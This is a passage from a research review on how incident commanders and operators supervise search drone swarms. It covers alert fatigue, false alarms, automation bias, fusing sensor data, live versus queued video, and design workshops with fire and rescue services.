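Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies. They estimated the break-even point at 65 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 per cent. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* puts it at around 75 per cent and notes that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

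A fire service cannot use the 70 per cent rule to judge a search detector. "Reliability" in these analyses means the share of all cases that the software gets right, including those where there is nothing to find and it gives no alert. The detector on the hillside scores 99.5 per cent on that measure, far above the break-even point, yet more than 98 per cent of its alerts are false. Rein and colleagues met the same problem with software that predicts when aircraft will come too close together. It passed their test when they counted many cases where it correctly gave no alert, and failed when they counted none. They also looked for a break-even point in the share of alerts that are true, which would be much more useful for a search, but the data did not support one.

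Wickens and Dixon included only studies in which people could see all the raw data. One person cannot watch forty videos at once, so an operator without alerts would miss most of what the drones film. Alerts could therefore be worth having even if most of them are false. The best way to find out would be to run the same search twice, once with alerts and once with several people sharing the video feeds.

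### Believing a false alert

People who supervise several drones do not always doubt a false alarm. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed 90-second recordings, approximately, of DroneResponse missions to 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience. In one recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. Five of the seven with drone experience accepted that somebody was there.

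The online workers answered 23 per cent of the questions about the mission with the false detection correctly, compared with 62.5 per cent when a drone had correctly recognised mist. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. Their experiment cannot show this, because nobody watched a version without explanations and the two missions differed in other ways. Many participants also said they had trouble recognising objects in the video of the false detection, so some may have accepted the drone's report because they could not see well enough to reject it.

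Participants checked the video less when two drones reported something at once. With a single event, more than 80 per cent of the online workers looked at the video or said they wanted to. With two events, only about 20 per cent looked at both videos. In two-event missions, 64 per cent understood what both drones were doing when the explanations were brief, compared with 48 per cent when they were detailed. There were about 16 people per recording, so the difference is two or three people. The most common complaint was that things happened too fast. One expert thought a change in the weather should not have been an alert.

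These participants had not yet seen dozens of false alerts, so their behaviour probably resembles the first few minutes of a mission. An operator might trust alerts too readily at first and later ignore too many of them, but a short experiment would detect only the initial over-trust.

### What hospital alarms can teach a fire service

Hospitals have the best measurements of alert fatigue in real work. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* collects figures from several studies. Between 85 and 99.4 per cent of clinical alarms are invalid, and nurses in intensive care face up to 350 alarms per bed per day, or about one every four minutes. As a result, they respond measurably more slowly to real events. The detector on the hillside would raise more than 350 alerts in an hour.

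Alert fatigue probably affects firefighters as well as nurses. In both settings, a sensitive device monitors for something rare, and the person who has to respond has other urgent work. Experience and a strong sense of duty do not seem to protect nurses from alert fatigue, so there is little reason to expect them to protect firefighters.

The details are less likely to carry over. A nurse can check the patient and find a loose sensor, and over a long shift can learn which alarms that patient tends to set off. A swarm operator usually has only another picture from the air, often of ground they have never seen. Searches are also much shorter than a nurse's career, so operators may have less time to become cynical, but also less time to learn what real alerts look like. Nurses also visit patients whose monitors are silent, while a fire crew may never visit a gully that produced no alert. The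 hospital figures are therefore useful for judging how operators will respond to alerts (compliance), but of very little use for judging how far they will trust the absence of alerts (reliance).

Computer security teams have a similar problem. The same source cites a 2023 survey by a security company, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67 per cent of them and considered 83 per cent false. Analysts learned to ignore whole classes of alert that ordinary activity on their network explained. The habit is generally sensible, but it would lead them to miss an attack that looked like ordinary activity, just as an operator who ignores every warm shape in a boulder field would miss a person lying there.

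### Grading and grouping alerts

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 core studies of ways to filter, prioritise, connect and explain security alerts. There is much less direct evidence for drones. The most relevant work from 2025 and 2026 consists of an experiment with simulated drones, Sautenkov and colleagues' simulation without human operators, and descriptions of new designs. Comparable measurements from emergency control rooms are hard to find. The case for any remedy at a fire therefore rests mostly on arithmetic and on evidence from other jobs.

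Graded alerts interrupt the operator less when the evidence is weaker. In an experiment reported in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025), one person supervised six simulated drones that searched a town for 18 to 20 people in 20 minutes. The detector had two confidence thresholds. Above the higher one, the drone stopped and waited for the operator. Between the two, the drone took a closer look by itself while the operator saw a temporary alert, which the drone then upgraded or dismissed.

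This gives doubtful sightings a second look without any work from the operator. But each high-confidence false alert stops a drone until the operator is free, and an expired alert may have shown a real person. Keeping the dismissed sightings on the map as faint marks would be safer, because somebody could return to them later.

The operators set both thresholds or accepted the defaults, and could use different thresholds for easy and difficult ground. They seldom made changes once the search had started. Without help, they changed the settings or an area's difficulty rating an average of 2.25 times per mission. The defaults therefore matter a great deal, even when operators can change them.

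*Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) describes a more finely graded alert. The display silently turns yellow as a score approaches the threshold, turns red with a single chime when the score passes it, and flashes if the score stays there for more than ten seconds. The operator can move the threshold with a slider during the flight. Whether this prevents fatigue depends on how often the score passes the threshold. Six chimes a minute would be annoying, and firefighters already have strong views about audio because firegrounds are noisy.

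Batching means holding alerts back and showing them together. If the operator on the hillside got a batch every five minutes, it would contain about 30 alerts and take more than seven minutes to check at 15 seconds each. Batching saves time only if people can check a page of small pictures faster than the same pictures one by one. If they needed two seconds for each, the batch would take a minute, but they might miss more. The walker's picture would wait two and a half minutes on average before anybody saw it. The commander should decide whether that delay is acceptable, because it depends on how fast the fire is moving.

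Grouping alerts by place has a clearer benefit. The drones in UAV-SwarmAgent took a picture every 16 metres, and each picture covered about 170 metres of ground, so a drone flying straight over a fire would photograph it about ten times. Sautenkov and colleagues suggest combining neighbouring pictures into one report. The same method could prevent a new alert each time a drone passes the same rock, as long as the software still reports a person who later sits down beside it.

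### Ranking alerts and handing them to someone else

A ranked list shows every alert, with the most likely sightings at the top. When alerts arrive faster than the operator can check them, the operator never reaches the bottom of the list. If an operator needs 15 seconds per alert and six arrive each minute, at least two of the six go unchecked. The cut-off then depends on how busy the operator is rather than on a deliberate choice.

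Barr and colleagues tested ranking as part of a software assistant, which recommended up to three actions at a time, such as answering an alert, changing a threshold or freeing a stuck drone. With the assistant, operators found 20 per cent more people and searched 26 per cent more ground, and their workload scores hardly changed. They also adjusted the detection settings or difficulty ratings 6.75 times per mission, mostly on the assistant's advice. The gain in people found is uncertain, because its p-value of 0.04 came from a one-sided test and would be about 0.08 on the more usual two-sided test. Since the assistant did several things at once, it is unclear from this experiment how much ranking contributed.

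Barr and colleagues also ran simulated replays of eight earlier missions, and the results suggest that the operators had been getting too many alerts. Raising the alert thresholds halfway through, rather than lowering them or leaving them alone, led to the most people being found in five missions. Leaving them alone was best in the other three.

The designers made the assistant put stuck drones first, because operators who left them waiting typically found fewer people. That makes sense if the aim is to find as many people as possible in 20 minutes, but a commander might not want a possible casualty to wait behind a stuck drone. Longo warns that an interface's priorities can become fixed in an organisation's routines and procedures. A fire service that trained with this assistant for a few years might come to regard "free the drone first" as its own policy, although nobody there had chosen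 it.

An assistant can also add to what operators have to read. In an early version, Barr and colleagues put the assistant's advice and the drones' alerts in separate tabs. Operators felt under pressure to answer the drones and often missed the advice, so the team put both in one list with different colours.

The alerts could go to human assistants instead. On the hillside, 91 seconds of checking per minute would fully occupy one and a half people. Keeping each person busy for no more than 70 per cent of the time would take three people. If they made no mistakes, the operator would hear about a real sighting roughly once every ten minutes. The reviewers in the Japanese search did this kind of work, although not live. They reduced thousands of flagged images to four, and the search team never had to look at the rest.

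This is probably the most dependable remedy for a service that can spare the people, but it makes the assistants' judgement a second threshold. A tired assistant may begin to reject anything doubtful. The commander should tell the assistants how sure they need to be before they pass something on, and this may change during the incident. The commander may want to hear about every possible sighting when one crew is free and an hour of daylight is left, but only about the strong ones when all six crews are busy.

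### A threshold the commander can use

Commanders need to know how each setting would affect the search, and most could not work that out from a slider that runs from 0.1 to 0.9. For example, one setting might find 95 people in a hundred and produce six false alerts a minute, while another finds 80 and produces one. The service would have to measure these rates beforehand in similar terrain and weather. The commander could then choose a setting in a few seconds and let the operator make the change.

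Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, studied this balance between misses and false alarms with a drone simulator in which a person searched for military targets alongside the software. A person who is also watching the video can catch some of the software's misses, so a strict threshold is safer there than where the detector is searching alone. An operator with forty drones can do this for only a small part of the ground.

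The best threshold also depends on where the missing person is likely to be. In the earlier example, the gully is a fifth of the hillside but has an 80 per cent chance of containing the walker, so a tile of gully is 16 times as likely to show the walker as a tile of meadow. The detector finds only half the people under trees and nine in ten in the open. If it wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of empty tiles in both places, an alert from the gully is still more than eight times as likely to be real. It would make sense to accept weaker sightings in the gully and require stronger ones over the meadow, which would give the operator fewer alerts without hiding those from the gully.

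## Fused pictures or raw sensor data

Somebody has to judge the alerts that pass the commander's threshold. With forty drones, that person usually starts from a marker that software has assembled from several drones' records, and may not be able to open the videos behind it. Fusing the records makes a large swarm manageable, but it also makes the commander depend on the software's choices about which records belong together and how much weight each one gets.

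### How several records become one marker

The software first works out where each detection belongs on the map. It combines the position of the warm pixels in the picture with the drone's GPS position, its height, the angle of its camera and a model of the ground. Small errors in these inputs add up. If a drone 60 metres above level ground points its camera 45 degrees downwards, a two-degree error in that angle moves the dot on the map by about four metres, and a GPS error can move it further. The map usually shows only the dot, so the commander can't see how uncertain the position is or which side the drone looked from.

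The software then decides which detections come from the same object. If it merges any two within ten metres of each other, two walkers sitting six metres apart become one marker, and a crew may set off with only one stretcher. Under the same rule, a walker who moves 30 metres between passes becomes two markers. In both cases the map shows only one interpretation of the detections.

Finally, the software combines the scores. A common method uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A score of 0.9 gives odds of 9 to 1, and a score of 0.1 gives odds of 1 to 9. If a person was as likely as not to be there before any drone looked (even prior odds), and the sensors' errors are independent, the software can simply multiply:

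9 × 1/9 = 1, which is a probability of 0.5

If thick smoke leaves two sensors with no evidence either way, each would report 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds also gives 1, so the marker gets the same score.

| Sensor scores | Fused score | What the commander would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither sensor found any evidence either way |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | The sensors contradict each other |
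| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.99 | The score is too high if both sensors made the same mistake |
| 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 | One sensor disagrees, but the score matches that of a single confident sensor |

In the smoke, another pass with the same cameras would probably waste time. When one sensor reports 0.9 and the other 0.1, at least one of them is badly wrong, and a closer look could show which. To tell these cases apart, the commander needs a second number, or at least a mark that shows conflict. Independence is also a strong assumption, because the same object can mislead both sensors, just as a hot boulder can fool both drones under a rule that requires two to agree.

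A drone that detects nothing raises a harder problem, because the software has to decide how much weight to give that result. With the detection rates from the earlier example (nine in ten people in the open, half of those under trees), detecting nothing over open ground divides the odds that someone is there by about ten, while detecting nothing over trees only halves them. Suppose the other drones' evidence gives the warm shape a score of 0.9, and a third drone films the spot through branches and detects nothing. With the right rate for trees, the fused score falls to 0.82. If the software uses the open-ground rate everywhere, the score falls to 0.47, which may be too low to raise an alert, and the commander would not learn that the software had counted an obstructed view as strong evidence that nobody was there.

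### The case for each

The main argument for fusion is that one operator can't watch forty video feeds at once. *Scalable Target Detection for Large Robot Teams* (Wang, Kolling and colleagues, 2011) notes that monitoring video begins to exceed an operator's abilities before there are ten cameras. A fused map can stay the same size however many drones contribute to it.

Some fusion methods keep the original pictures. Wang and colleagues describe displays that project each drone's current video onto the matching part of a map. Adding drones refreshes the map more often without giving the operator more windows to watch. This works from the air because the camera sees the ground from a fairly constant distance. It works poorly for ground robots, because walls and rubble block their view and objects appear larger as the robots approach. A person still interprets the pictures, so the map avoids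 the problem of the fused 0.5.

Raw data lets a commander check a report and see things that no detector was built to find. A program trained to recognise people will not report a rucksack beside the track, a locked gate on the escape route or a burned footbridge, but someone watching the video might. People can then add what they know to the shared picture. In Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues' *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), operators guided a swarm searching for a single target and used a tablet to mark hazardous areas that the swarm had no information about. Once somebody had seen the burned bridge, a commander could mark it in the same way.

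Both arguments are sound, and they apply to different amounts of data. A commander can check one doubtful marker against its video, but cannot notice every unexpected object in forty videos.

### Live video or selected pictures

Researchers at Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon began comparing live video with stored pictures when their robots still needed a lot of steering. In *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Video in Multi-Robot Search* (Velagapudi, Wang and colleagues, 2008), people directed four simulated robots using either live video or panoramas that they could examine at any time. They searched somewhat better with live video. The researchers thought panoramas might do better with larger teams, but *Scaling effects for synchronous vs. asynchronous video in multi-robot search* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) found that live video and panoramas gave very similar overall performance with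 4, 8 and 12 robots. People marked victims' positions slightly more accurately with live video.

Wang and colleagues then built a display that chose which pictures the operator saw first. Its software stored every video frame, worked out how much ground each one showed, and put the frames with the most ground the operator had not yet seen at the front of a queue. The software did not look for victims, so the operator still saw raw pictures.

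Thirty-two people who had never controlled robots took part in the test. Each person supervised 12 simulated robots in a large office building for 15 minutes with live video and 15 minutes with the queue.

| Average per session | Live video | Picture queue |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| Victims on camera but not marked | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| False marks | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Times the operator drove a robot by hand | 21 | 5 |

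The difference in victims found was not statistically significant, but the reductions in missed victims and false marks were. Wang and colleagues stress the fall in missed victims because thoroughness matters in rescue work. But adding the victims found to those missed suggests that fewer victims appeared on camera in the queue sessions, about 16 compared with 18. On these averages, people marked 53 per cent of the victims on camera with the queue and 49 per cent with live video. The queue's clearer benefits were fewer false marks and lower self-rated workload.

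Brooks, Scerri and colleagues' *Asynchronous Control with ATR for Large Robot Teams* (2011), a follow-up with 30 people, reported a similar pattern. People found about the same number of victims with a queue as with live video, but missed 7.2 with the queue and 8.7 with the video. Overall workload did not differ this time. Lewis, Wang and colleagues (2012) reviewed the series and concluded that panoramas only relieved overload, while the queue also combined information from different robots. They attribute the improvement to combining that information.

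The simulated victims never moved, and Wang and colleagues expected moving targets to need more sophisticated methods. A stored picture of a collapsed room may still be accurate after five minutes, but a picture of a track near a fire may not be. On the hillside, each picture would at least need to be labelled with its age, and pictures of the fire's edge would have to expire.

Viewers of live video also have to work out where things are. In *Human-Robot Interaction with Drones and Drone Swarms in Law Enforcement Clearing Operations*, Stone, Schnieders and colleagues (2019) showed police officers recorded video from one or three drones searching a building. Officers watched the three-drone video on one screen or three. They had to say whether someone was hiding in the building and mark the room on a paper map.

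Across 40 viewings, the officers were right 35 times, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays, though the sample was too small to show that the three-drone displays were equally accurate. The officers rated three drones as more mentally demanding than one, even with a separate screen for each. In the 20 single-drone viewings, they always judged correctly whether anyone was there, but twice marked the wrong room. Aligning the video with a map should reduce this kind of error, which can put an officer who goes through the wrong door in serious danger.

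In the same paper's first experiment, officers searched a real building with and without a drone scouting ahead. With the drone they missed one of nine hidden people instead of three, but took 216 seconds instead of 110. Stone and colleagues hoped that a swarm would recover the lost time, but the swarm experiment could not test this because the officers in it only watched recordings.

### Every drone or the whole group

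A display can also fuse information about the drones themselves, showing what the group is doing instead of where each member is. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) describes the largest experiment on this, an online game in which players pushed an object with a swarm of simple simulated robots. Some players saw every robot, some saw only an outline around the swarm, and others saw its average position, with or without an ellipse showing its spread.

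Players who saw the average and the ellipse finished fastest, followed by those who saw only the average. Players who saw every robot came third, and those who saw the outline were slowest, because one robot stuck behind an obstacle stretched the outline across the screen. Becker and colleagues had predicted that performance would fall as the display showed less.

The game is a poor guide to searching. Every robot received the same command, so a player who noticed one in trouble could not give it a separate order. On the hillside, the operator can redirect a single drone, which may be the only one over the gully. The researchers also recorded times only for completed games, so the results leave out players who gave up.

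In Roundtree, Cody and colleagues' *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (2020), people had more influence over the outcome. Each participant helped four groups of 200 simulated drones choose the best of several sites, much as a bee colony chooses a new home. The drones explored, reported back and built support for a site. The participant could encourage them to investigate a site, tell them to abandon it or make the final choice. Twenty-eight people saw every drone as a moving symbol. Another 28 saw one icon per group, shaded to show how many drones were exploring or had settled on a site.

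People with the group icons chose the best site 88 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for those who saw every drone. They also took slightly less time, 4.0 minutes per decision instead of 4.3. Without human help, the drones chose correctly about 74 per cent of the time, so on average people who saw all 800 drones sped up the decisions but barely improved their accuracy.

The two groups came from different universities, so the display may not explain the whole difference. But the people who saw every drone had more video-game experience and scored slightly higher on a test of spatial reasoning, which, if anything, should have helped them.

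The group icons had their own weaknesses. People who used them told the drones to abandon the best site more often. They also relied heavily on pop-up windows of exact numbers, partly because the icons did not show which group was supporting a site. Sometimes a few drones got lost and kept exploring a site after the order to abandon it, so the window still showed some support and people repeated the order. Roundtree and colleagues suggest showing zero support after the order is given, and removing lost drones from the detailed display after a while. This would prevent needless commands, but at a fire it would also hide that several drones were missing. Showing a separate count of lost drones would solve both problems.

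Heat maps are another way to summarise a search. *Fostering Trust Through User Interface Design in Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (Ahlskog, Bahodi and colleagues, 2024) tested one with ten Swedish search-and-rescue professionals, nine of them trained drone pilots. Each supervised two simulated missions of about ten minutes. In one, the map included a heat map of where a missing person was most likely to be, based on how far lost people in past cases had travelled from their last known position. The individual drones and their videos stayed on screen, so the experiment did not test whether a heat map could replace them.

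The pilots found the heat-map mission slightly more mentally demanding but less frustrating, and their overall workload was a little lower. Ahlskog and colleagues report greater trust, but answers to only one of the 12 trust questions changed significantly. Even if the heat map had no effect, 12 independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 46 per cent of the time. Only 20 per cent of the pilots correctly answered how many drones were flying over the heat map.

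The drones swept the area in parallel lines whatever the heat map showed. One pilot wanted to start the search at the most likely location, which seems an obvious use of such a map. A display like this could make the tracking condition appear satisfied because it shows the commander's reasons, even though those reasons don't affect the drones' route. The heat map should either change the route or make it easy for the operator to change it.

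Xu and colleagues made FleetScape's miniature 3D model the centre of the display, and most pilots used it as their main view. In earlier versions, the researchers tried to make it the only view, but pilots also needed a flat map and a text list of each drone's status. In the final study, pilots looked at the flat map when they couldn't tell which way to turn a drone in the model. The study didn't compare FleetScape with another display, so it cannot show whether the model helped more than an ordinary map would have. But it suggests that a single fused picture is unlikely to serve every purpose, even for an experienced pilot.

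### Showing doubt, sources and reasons

Experiments suggest that putting more information on the screen can help people follow what the drones are doing without helping them catch the drones' mistakes. This matters if fusion hides disagreement, because showing more information is the obvious remedy.

Brooks and colleagues tested a simple form of this. A detector looked for colours typical of victims' clothes and skin and moved likely pictures up the queue. Half the people who used the queue also saw a box drawn round each suspected victim. The researchers added false boxes to match the error rate they expected from real pictures.

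People who saw the boxes made 52.9 per cent more false marks, although they did not miss more victims. They also reported a higher workload, probably because they had to judge the boxes as well as the pictures. Some of the extra marks were duplicates, made when pictures of an already marked victim returned to the queue with a new box and people marked the same victim two or three times. Better software could prevent that. Even so, the detector seems to have been more useful for choosing pictures than for pointing things out in them.

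Explanations in words and pictures raise similar difficulties. When Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed an early design to 26 students, 83 per cent could not understand or check all the simultaneous events. The researchers then moved a short message, such as the event and the drone's response, next to the drone's symbol on the map. They also put video stills in the explanation box so that people would not have to look across the screen for evidence.

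Both changes made the explanations easier to follow, but some participants then looked at the pictures in the box instead of the live video. The box showed frames that supported the drone's decision. If a drone mistakes a boulder for a person, the frame in which the boulder looks most like a person is of little use for checking that decision. The box could also show the frame with the lowest score, or the view from a drone that recorded nothing.

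The redesigned display gave people less to read by leaving out the detailed explanation when a drone reported high confidence, but such reports can be wrong. In one recording, two drones reported high confidence, and one had detected mist that was not there. Only two of the seven people with drone experience noticed the error. In another recording, which had the same kinds of event but included detailed explanations, five of the seven found the person in the video but were unsure about the mist. Neither version reliably helped people catch the false report, although more of the online workers knew what both drones were doing when they used the brief one.

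Shorter explanations did not make the work feel easier either. The online workers' median workload was 86 out of 100 with brief explanations of two events and 84.5 with detailed ones. In two recordings with a single event, the medians were 66 and 72.5. The number of events seems to have affected workload more than the amount of text about each.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suspect that asking people to inspect the video when a drone is unsure would work better than showing a confidence score. They did not test this, but it fits their results. An operator shown a score of 0.6 has more to read and must still decide what to do about it, but would know what to check from a message such as "Two drones disagree, open both pictures."

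As FleetScape's drones scanned a building, points appeared on the model, coloured by how confident the system was in each part of the scan. Several pilots used the points to judge which areas the drones had covered. One turned them off because they cluttered the view, and another confused them with the inspection points and became unsure what the drones were doing. All the pilots had the same display available, so the study cannot show whether the colours helped them find a bad scan. Testing that would require planting errors in the scans and showing the colours to only some of the participants.

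### Do people look behind the picture?

A fused map with the raw data one click away may offer the benefits of both, depending on how often operators open the raw data. In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study, few of the online workers checked both videos when two drones reported something at once, and an operator with forty drones would often have more than two reports to check.

The earlier search experiments support the same conclusion. People using the picture queue could still select any robot on the map, watch its live video and drive it. In Brooks and colleagues' study, they took over a robot by hand less than once per session on average, compared with 16 times when they had live video from all the robots. Much of this drop came from work they no longer needed to do, since they could mark a victim on a stored picture without stopping the robot. But Wang and colleagues warn that operators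 who work this way lose their overview of the system and may miss errors caused by interactions between tasks.

Some people use the raw sensor data when they have a reason to distrust the fused picture. FleetScape's simulation sometimes gave a drone a false GPS position, which also put its miniature in the wrong place on the model. After an alert about the GPS loss, the pilots used the model only for rough positioning and the drone's camera for precise flying. One pilot said the model made them more confident about flying without the live picture. That confidence would be dangerous if a position error came without an alert, because the misplaced miniature would look the same as a correctly placed one.

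Opening the source also takes attention away from everything else. In an early version of FleetScape, selecting a drone made the model centre on it, zoom in and follow it. Pilots complained that they lost track of the wider mission, so Xu and colleagues made the movement gentler. A commander who opens a full-screen video of the warm shape could miss a change in the wind. The video should open beside the map, so the fire and the crews stay visible.

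One of the Swedish pilots saw a possible object and wanted to stop a drone there to investigate, but the system only let pilots land a drone in an emergency or abort the mission. Raw video is much less useful if the operator can't ask for a better view. From a still picture, an operator may never be able to tell whether a warm shape under branches is a person.

Designers can make checking part of the task so that people do not have to remember it. In the system shown in *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (2023), five simulated drones fly towards 12 possible casualties. As a drone approaches one, a picture opens and slowly sharpens. The user has a reason to look, because deciding before the drone arrives that nobody is there saves the rest of the trip. But the system also rewards early answers, so a hurried user might dismiss a real person while the picture is still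 blurred. In a search for people, it would be safer to let an early "yes" speed up the response but require a clear picture before accepting a "no".

Another solution is to have someone else do the checking. For *Industry Led Use-Case Development for Human-Swarm Operations*, Clark, Naiseh and colleagues asked 11 professionals from defence and maritime organisations to plan how people would work with a swarm after a disaster. In the combined plan, an operator manages the drones, while an analyst screens the drones' reports, asks for more images and decides where to send rescuers. Clark and colleagues argue, citing Divband Soorati and colleagues, that swarm displays have to condense information to limit workload. They also ask how a display should show the number of drones that agree or disagree about an object.

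Showing that number would help an analyst decide what to check. Suppose the map has 60 markers, each takes 15 seconds to check against its sources, and the drones disagree about six. Checking all 60 takes 15 minutes, but checking the six takes 90 seconds. The commander could then see "confirmed by the analyst", "drones disagree" or "not checked" beside each marker, and open a marker's pictures only when a decision about a crew depends on it. This would not catch errors that all the drones share, so the analyst should also check a few of the markers they agree on.

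The walker may be in an area where the drones reported nothing, so there is no marker to open. Wang and colleagues' queue suggests a way to check such areas, because it ranked pictures by how much new ground they showed, whether or not a detector had found anything. After 15 minutes, the first ten pictures showed 70 per cent of the area the robots had covered, and the first hundred showed 90 per cent. Brooks and colleagues' version multiplied each picture's priority by a detection score between 0.1 and 1. A picture in which the detector found nothing could therefore fall to a tenth of its original priority, even if it showed a rucksack.

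Once the drones finished with the gully, an analyst could go through pictures chosen only to cover the ground. A hundred pictures at five seconds each would take just over eight minutes. The analyst would still miss some people, as the participants in these experiments did. Pictures that show more ground also tend to show people smaller, so for this job the software should choose closer views, even though the analyst would then have more pictures to check.

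## Workshops and trials with fire and rescue services

Many participants in the experiments so far were students, online workers or pilots in quiet rooms. Researchers have also taken swarm designs to firefighters and rescue teams, first with maps and tablets and later with real drones over exercise fires. As the settings became more realistic, researchers could watch what responders did as well as ask what they thought.

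### A forest fire on a table

In *Drone Swarms in Forest Firefighting*, Bjurling, Granlund and colleagues (2020) asked two Swedish fire departments that already flew single drones how they would use a swarm. Three unit commanders and five firefighters trained as drone operators each attended one of two workshops. They had a printed map, pens and coloured plastic cubes to represent drones, fire engines and crews. They spent 90 minutes explaining how they would fight a forest fire with one drone, then another 90 minutes working through the same fire with a swarm.

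An operator with one drone locates the fire, looks for access roads and water, and works out with the commander how the fire will spread. The operator then stays close to the commander while the crews work. The drone often sits on the ground to save its battery and goes up only every 10 to 15 minutes to update the overview.

The imagined swarm would do much more. In dry weather it would form a line several kilometres long and sweep a high-risk area. If one drone detected a possible fire, others would come to check while the rest closed the gap in the line. During the fire, drones would light the crews' way, bring them food and drop water along a line the operator drew on a tablet. A few would stay behind for days or weeks to watch for new flames.

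From this scenario Bjurling and colleagues built a model in which the operator works at four levels.

| Level | What the operator directs | Example on the hillside |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm | All the drones together | Search the ground north of the fire |
| Subgroup | Some drones with a task of their own | Light the track for one crew |
| Single drone | One drone, sometimes by hand | Go down for a closer look at the warm shape |
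| Sensor or cargo | A camera, a lamp or a load | Switch from ordinary video to thermal |

Operators move between the first three levels as the mission develops, and use the cameras throughout. Most swarm experiments cover only the top two levels, so they leave out a hard part of the job, which is keeping track of 39 drones while flying the fortieth by hand.

The model also has a "Level 0", where the unit commander deals with the operator and the swarm together. Bjurling and colleagues left it out because it was peripheral to their study, but it matters most for control of the incident. The commander's reasons for searching the gully before anywhere else reach the drones through this level, so an operator could be skilled at the other four levels and still search the wrong ground.

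### Asking about equipment nobody has used

The two workshops produced very similar scenarios. This may be because the ideas follow naturally from fighting forest fires, or because both groups had just heard the same talk about what swarms can do. Plastic cubes represented the machines, so problems such as losing a radio link or mistaking a rock for a person came up only if a participant thought of them.

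New equipment changes the work it was meant to support, so people who do the work today cannot simply report what they will need. Researchers call this the envisioned world problem. Bjurling and colleagues list four weaknesses of predictions about future work. Different people imagine different versions of the future, each version leaves a lot out, parts of it may contradict the evidence, and its supporters can become too sure that they have foreseen all the consequences.

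Their remedy was to begin with the existing job and extend it, so the participants first fought the fire with one drone. This makes the needs they stated fairly believable, since firefighters know from experience that they have to find roads and water. The approach is much less useful for predicting new habits, such as whether a commander with a swarm would delay a decision to wait for one more picture.

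### Watching the victim and losing the drone

In *The Next Generation of Human-Drone Partnerships*, Agrawal, Abraham and colleagues (2020) describe designing DroneResponse with 15 emergency responders in South Bend in 2019. They started with paper layouts, then moved to a prototype with simulated drones searching a river. Working with the prototype brought out problems that a discussion might have missed. Before the later sessions, the researchers used illustrated cards to teach the firefighters about common design faults that harm situation awareness.

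One card covered attentional tunnelling, which means fixing on one source of information so long that you neglect others. To prevent it, the first design kept every drone's status on the screen beside the video. The firefighters objected. "When we find a victim we don't care about anything else," one said. They wanted the video of a possible victim to fill the screen, and to go through sightings one by one. The researchers agreed and created a separate job for a technical operator who would only manage the drones.

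In another scenario, a drone flew out of its search area and off the screen. The firefighters recognised this and then stopped following the drone, although the side panel still showed its status. One said afterwards that they had not been "snoozing" but had not known what was going on. The researchers added alarms and made the technical operator responsible for stray drones.

Full-screen video suits someone deciding whether a shape in the water is a body or a log, but not someone who has to notice a change in the wind. A technical operator watching the drones may miss that change too. So if a service adopts the firefighters' design, the incident commander should probably not be the one watching the video.

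The firefighters also asked whether the detector would work on infrared pictures, since people look different in infrared than in the pictures used to train it. For the tracing condition to hold, somebody at the scene must be able to answer such questions. The researchers agreed to show reminders of conditions that could affect the drones, such as darkness, high wind and poor visibility.

### How much video responders want

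In *Playbook for UAS*, Gale, Karasinski and Hillenius had seven people test a tablet display for directing a simulated swarm. Some were members of a disaster rescue team and others were drone researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center. All seven thought live video would be the most useful sensor. In *Global Public-Safety Project Wants Data-driven Drones During Disasters*, Reagan (2019) reported a similar view from a workshop in Greece, where fire and rescue services named constant, real-time data as one of the main benefits of drones.

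For their master's thesis, *User Interface Design for UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue* (2022), Bahodi, Hoang and Buchholdt had two senior sergeants at the Danish Emergency Management Agency direct two real drones from a tablet. The sergeants were responsible for the agency's drone searches and for more than 60 operators. They worried that several drones would send more video than a team could take in, and wanted software to notify them only when it found something. They would then study the picture on the 50-inch screen in their van, because a tablet was too small. *Challenges and Requirements in Multi-Drone Interfaces* (2023), which covers three sessions with the Danish emergency services, also lists how to handle several video feeds among the open questions.

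These answers conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers asked different questions. A person choosing the best sensor will probably choose video, but will want fewer feeds when imagining a dozen at once. The South Bend firefighters wanted to examine one sighting at a time, which is compatible with both preferences. But a display that shows video only after a detection leaves out the ground where the drones reported nothing, and none of these groups asked for a way to check that ground.

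### Saying and doing

Bahodi and colleagues expected the sergeants to want a lot of control and gave them three ways to exercise it. The sergeants could send selected drones to a point, mark places for drones to inspect or avoid, or direct a leader that other drones would follow. They saw a use for all three, but would have preferred the drones to plan the search, decide when to return for a new battery and involve a person only when necessary. They said they did not need to know at all times where each drone was.

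While using the tablet, however, they kept looking up to check that the drones were at a safe height. A sergeant trying to select a second drone accidentally sent the first one towards it. The two seemed about to collide on the map, and the tablet had no height control, which caused a brief panic.

Perhaps the sergeants would happily ignore the drones' positions once they trusted the software to keep the drones apart, but this prototype gave them little reason to trust it. Its map did not show height properly, and the sergeants knew that two of the three control methods depended on researchers flying the drones by hand. They could check the drones by looking up because there were only two, both nearby. This would not work with forty drones behind a ridge. Researchers relying on interviews alone would have learned that the sergeants wanted automation, but not that they glanced at the sky to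 check the drones.

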